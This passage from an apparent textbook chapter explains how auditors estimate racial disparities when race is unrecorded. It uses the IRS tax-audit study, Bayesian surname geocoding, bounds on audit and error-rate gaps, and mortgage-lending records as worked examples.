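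### Inferring race for 148 million tax returns

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, used about 148 million individual returns for 2014, of which the IRS had selected 780,627 for ordinary audits. The IRS does not record race, so the researchers calculated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name, surname and census block group.

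The calculation uses Bayes' rule. With *x* for the minority share of the area, and *m* and *o* for the shares of minority people and of other people nationally who have a given surname,

probability of belonging to the minority = *xm* / [*xm* + (1 − *x*)*o*]

Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding uses a person's surname and the minority share of their area to estimate the probability that they belong to the minority. Suppose 2% of minority people and 0.5% of everyone else have a certain surname. In Area 2 of the invented city, where the minority share is 30%, the probability that someone with that surname belongs to the minority is 0.006 / (0.006 + 0.0035), or 63%. It is 31% in Area 1 and 97% in Area 4. The method assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race.

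Elzayn and colleagues then estimated the racial gap in two ways. The probabilistic estimate counts a taxpayer with a 63% probability of being Black as 0.63 of a Black taxpayer and 0.37 of a non-Black one. It applies the neighbourhood model to groups of people with the same probability instead of to neighbours. The linear estimate uses ecological regression with these probabilities instead of area shares.

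By the probabilistic estimate, the IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points and a ratio of 2.9. By the linear estimate, the gap is 1.34 points and the ratio is 4.7. The first gap is 60% of the second, so gamma is 0.60 for these probabilities, far higher than in the vaccination study.

### Checking the signs in North Carolina

The two estimates are lower and upper bounds if two differences have the same sign, which the method for area data also assumes. Black taxpayers must face more audits than non-Black taxpayers with the same probability of being Black, and among taxpayers of the same race, audits must become more common as that probability rises.

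Elzayn and colleagues had reasons to expect both. Black Americans are less likely to be married, and unmarried parents may have more trouble meeting the credit's rules on which adult can claim a child. Some research also finds that Black people with more distinctively Black names have lower incomes, and a lower income may make an audit more likely.

To test the signs, Treasury economists matched tax returns to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race. They found a unique match for 47%, about 2.5 million records. Both differences were positive and statistically significant among all taxpayers and among EITC claimants. Both remained so when the economists reweighted the sample to resemble the country, and they found similar results using voter files from six other states. They could not establish the second sign among people who did not claim the credit, so the linear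 estimate may not be an upper bound for that group.

The main result hardly changed when the researchers inferred race from the block group alone. Each person's probability was then the Black share of their block group, so the estimates needed only what a table of audits by block group would contain. If the IRS had published such a table, outsiders could have calculated roughly the same range, though they would still have needed the matched voters to justify the signs.

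The individual returns allowed a separate analysis of people who claimed the credit. Black claimants were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely as other claimants to be audited. In the researchers' main breakdown, this difference among claimants accounts for 70% to 73% of the overall gap. Only 20% to 21% arises because Black taxpayers claim the credit more often, which is the mechanism behind the 2019 map. In other breakdowns, the share from the difference among claimants ranges from 32% to 83%.

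### What the selection algorithm was looking for

About three-quarters of the audited EITC returns came from a program called the Dependent Database, which selects returns automatically using rules and risk scores. The program does not use race as an input. Black claimants were audited at a higher rate than other claimants at every level of underpayment, so differences in underpayment do not fully explain the gap.

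To find out why, the researchers needed to know the true tax owed on returns that the IRS had not picked out as suspicious. The IRS audits a random sample of taxpayers each year for research, and these audits provided 71,878 such returns from 2010 to 2014. The researchers used the EITC claims among them to simulate different rules for selecting audits, always auditing 1.45% of claimants. The table uses the probabilistic estimate.

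| Returns selected for audit | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| The IRS's actual selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest overclaimed credits, if known in advance | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest underpaid tax of any kind, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest underpaid tax of any kind, if known in advance | 0.74% | 1.63% |

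The IRS designed its main program to find overclaimed credits, and a simulated algorithm designed to do the same produces nearly the same gap as the real program. An algorithm designed to find underpaid tax of any kind reverses the gap. Large credit overclaims usually involve a child the taxpayer was not entitled to claim, an error more common on Black taxpayers' returns. The largest underpayments come mostly from people who hide so much business income that they appear poor enough to qualify for the credit, and those people are disproportionately non-Black.

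Prediction errors widen the gap from 1.1 points, if the algorithm is given the exact overclaims, to 1.75, if it has to predict them. One likely reason is that the IRS uses birth records to check who a child's parents are, and those records more often omit the father for children claimed by Black taxpayers.

The IRS's algorithm is confidential, so the simulations provide evidence about its aim but do not directly test the algorithm. The data on matched voters show the signs only for audits that took place, so even the direction of the gap in the simulated audits depends on assuming that the two signs still match. The reversal is plausible, however, because the researchers can see which kinds of return each rule selects.

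Changing the aim would make audits more expensive, because auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that the additional tax found would far exceed the additional cost, but the IRS might have to audit fewer claimants in the short term.

### The IRS's response

In May 2023 IRS Commissioner Daniel Werfel wrote to the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee that initial internal findings supported the conclusion that the IRS might be auditing Black taxpayers disproportionately often, though with "substantial uncertainty". In September the IRS (2023) told the chairman that its work had validated the study's general findings. It promised far fewer audits by mail of the EITC and similar credits, and said it had changed how its risk scores used information about where children live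 and was piloting two other selection methods.

KSL's *IRS acts to address wide disparity in audit rates* reports that Black taxpayers made 21% of the claims for the credit but faced 43% of the audits concerning it. The 43% share matches the lower of the two estimates, a ratio of 2.9. With a ratio of 4.4, the share would be about 54%.

The IRS cut EITC audits significantly, according to TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025). But it had set no measurable goal for reducing the racial gap, and it planned to estimate the race of the people audited only after the new audits had closed. It agreed to monitor the demographics of audit selection every year. Cutting audits reduces the number of Black taxpayers affected, but the ratio between racial groups could stay the same if the IRS selected the remaining cases as before.

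### Why sorting people into groups biases the gap

Many audits that infer race assign each person to the most likely group, or to any group whose probability exceeds a cut-off, instead of using the probabilities as weights. They then compare the groups as if they had records of each person's race.

Suppose an auditor of the invented city has a list showing where each resident lives and whether they were flagged, but not which group they belong to. Most residents of Areas 3 and 4 belong to the minority, so the auditor classes all 2,000 people there as minority and everyone else as non-minority.

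| Treatment of the probabilities | Minority rate | Other rate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assign everyone to the likeliest group | 12.5% | 7.0% | 5.5 |
| Keep only people whose group is at least 80% certain | 14.0% | 6.0% | 8.0 |
| Weight everyone by probability | 11.7% | 8.0% | 3.7 |

If neighbours have the same flag rate whatever their group, the true gap is 3.7 points and sorting exaggerates it. Sorting puts the 400 minority residents of Areas 1 and 2, who have low flag rates, in the wrong group, which makes the minority rate look too high. But if each group has the same rate everywhere, the true gap is 10 points and sorting understates it, because each of the auditor's groups mixes members of both. Changing the cut-off also changes the estimated gap, even though the system stays the same.

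Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, identify the sources of bias from sorting people into racial groups and explain why it can overstate or understate a disparity. They propose weighting by probability instead, because its bias has a single, simpler source. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, show that if Black applicants are less likely to get a loan than White applicants with the same surname and address, the weighted estimate understates the gap. Weighting is correct only if race makes no difference to the outcome among people with the same name, address and other recorded traits. That might be true when a manager screens job applications on paper, but it is unlikely for most decisions.

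### Using surnames to separate neighbours

McCartan and colleagues instead assume that surname does not help predict the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and share the same recorded traits. Differences in outcomes between surnames then reveal differences in outcomes between races.

Suppose half of Area 2's 1,000 residents have surnames that are relatively common in the minority, and the name tables imply that 240 of these 500 people belong to the minority, compared with 60 of the other 500. The table shows how many people with each kind of surname the system would flag under two of the earlier sets of hidden cells.

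| Surnames in Area 2 | Residents | Minority residents | Flagged, regression version | Flagged, reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More common in the minority | 500 | 240 | 49 | 36 |
| Less common in the minority | 500 | 60 | 31 | 44 |
| Total | 1,000 | 300 | 80 | 80 |

Area 2 has 80 flags in both versions, but the counts by surname group differ. If the auditor finds 49 flags in one group and 31 in the other, the flag rates are 9.8% and 6.2%. The rates differ by 3.6 points and the groups' minority shares differ by 36 points, so the gap in Area 2 is 3.6 / 0.36 = 10 points. This is ecological regression with surname groups in place of areas. Because both groups are in the same area, contextual effects between areas do not bias the comparison.

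The assumption fails if the system uses names directly, or if surnames identify subgroups within a broad racial category. For example, an Asian American named Gupta is likely to have a higher income than other Asian Americans. McCartan and colleagues offer a way to adjust for such cases. The assumption may also fail in the tax study, which relied partly on evidence that Black people with distinctively Black names tend to have lower incomes than other Black people. If that is true of surnames as well as first names, surnames would predict audits even among Black neighbours, and the new method could overstate the gap.

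McCartan and colleagues tested the new method on North Carolina's voter file. The share of registered Democrats was 54.6 points higher among Black voters than among White voters. Weighting by probability gave a gap of 24.1 points, and the new method gave 48.5. In the earlier test with precinct totals from the same state, every method overshot by at least 11 points. An auditor with names is clearly better off than one with only totals, at least for an outcome like party registration.

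### When race and outcomes are in separate files

Sometimes the auditor has one file with outcomes and another with race, and can link them only through characteristics that appear in both, such as surname, ZIP code or income. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2021), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, work out which gaps are consistent with both files. For a gap in approval or flag rates, the Duncan–Davis bounds give these values, using cells such as "surname Jones, ZIP code 94122" instead of areas.

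The bounds are narrow only if the shared characteristics nearly determine either race or the outcome. Kallus and colleagues tried them on 14,903 US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, using county and income to stand in for race. The ranges all contained both the true gap in approval rates and zero, and adding income to county barely narrowed them. Elzayn and colleagues had names, addresses and nearly 150 million tax returns, but they report that these bounds could not even show which group the IRS audited more. They got a useful answer only by adding the assumption about signs.

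### Gaps in error rates

Besides how often a system flags each group, an auditor may also want to know how often it is wrong about each group. This requires each person's true outcome as well as the decision. In the fraud system, the true outcome is whether the claim contained an error.

| Measure | Meaning in the fraud system | Whose true outcome the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | Share of a group that the system flags | Nobody's |
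| True positive rate | Share of people with an error whom it flags | Everyone's |
| False positive rate | Share of people without an error whom it flags | Everyone's |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged people who have an error | Flagged people's |

These measures can give different results. If the system flags more minority claimants only because more of their claims contain errors, the flag rates differ but the false positive rates may be equal. A system with equal flag rates may still flag more innocent people in one group.

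Error rates are harder to bound because the number of innocent people in each group is also unknown. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 residents of Area 4 have made no error and the system wrongly flags 100 of them. If those 100 are exactly the area's 100 non-minority residents, the false positive rate is 0% for the minority and 100% for the others. At the other extreme, all 100 belong to the minority, and the non-minority residents are all innocent and unflagged. The system has then flagged 100 of the minority's 800 innocent members, a false positive rate of 12.5%, and the rate for the others is 0%.

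Kallus and colleagues derive the general formulas and apply them to warfarin, a blood-thinning drug whose safe dose varies greatly between patients. They fitted a dosing algorithm to the records of 4,891 White, Black and Asian patients whose correct dose doctors had already established, then hid the link between race and dose by putting them in separate files. Both files included genetic markers, which predicted race and dose well. The bounds were narrow enough to show that the algorithm was less likely to recommend a high dose to Asian patients who needed one than to other patients who did. Adding current medications to the markers also showed that the algorithm was more likely to recommend a high dose to Black patients who needed one than to all other patients who did. The comparison between White and Black patients remained unclear.

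Few auditors have such good data on the true outcome, because agencies rarely learn about errors in claims they did not investigate. The IRS's random research audits provide this information. Without similar data, an auditor can compare how often investigations of each group find an error, but not what share of innocent people in each group the system flagged.

### A small sample of the right people

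An auditor who cannot learn everyone's race may be able to learn it for a few people. The best people to ask are those with the rare outcome. In the invented city, the only missing number is how many of the 390 flagged residents belong to the minority, so the auditor could ask a random sample of 100 of them their race.

Suppose 63 of the 100 belong to the minority. That implies that about 246 of the 390 flagged residents do, which gives a flag rate of 12.9% for minority residents and 6.9% for others. Allowing for sampling error, the 95% range for the gap is 2.9 to 9.3 points, less than a fifth as wide as the plain bounds. A random sample of 100 residents of the whole city would contain only about ten flagged people, and its margin of error of around 12 points either way would be too wide to be of much use.

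The main risk is that some people won't answer. If 80 of the 100 reply and 50 of those belong to the minority, the minority share of the full 100 could be anywhere between 50% and 70%. Even before sampling error, the gap could be anywhere from 1.0 to 8.8 points. The auditor should pursue the missing replies before paying for a larger sample, since a larger sample would have the same problem if the same proportion of people didn't answer.

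An unrepresentative sample can still help with less demanding tasks. Elzayn and colleagues used their North Carolina voters to determine the two signs and to check the race probabilities, but not to estimate the size of the national gap. In the sample, the probabilities appeared somewhat too low for Black people who claimed the credit, and correcting them left the results largely unchanged.

### Mortgage records before and after 1989

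Data on American mortgage lending have gone from area totals to individual records that include race. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 made lenders report how many loans they made in each census tract. Critics of redlining could use the reports to show that lenders made fewer loans in Black neighbourhoods. But the totals didn't include the borrowers' race or the applications that lenders had turned down, so a tract with few loans might simply have had few applicants.

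A 1989 law extended the reports to cover individual applications, including the lender's decision and the applicant's race, sex and income. The first results, for 1990, showed that lenders rejected Black applicants more than twice as often as White ones. Researchers could also use the individual records to measure the within-area gap, which tract totals could not reveal, by comparing Black and White applicants with similar incomes in the same tract.

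The new records still lacked credit histories and debts, which lenders said explained the difference, so the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston collected these details from local lenders for a sample of the 1990 applications. Controlling for them reduced the gap in rejection rates between White applicants and Black and Hispanic applicants from 18 percentage points to about 8. Other economists disputed the quality of the data and the choice of controls, but the debate had moved from whether minority applicants did worse to why lenders treated applicants differently.

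Researchers have since used mortgage records to test methods of inferring race, because they can hide the recorded race, infer it and compare the results. Kallus and colleagues cite two such tests, in which using inferred race tended to overstate the true racial gap. Lenders are not allowed to ask car loan applicants their race, so nobody can run the same check on car loans. The CFPB nevertheless used inferred race in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans to minority borrowers.
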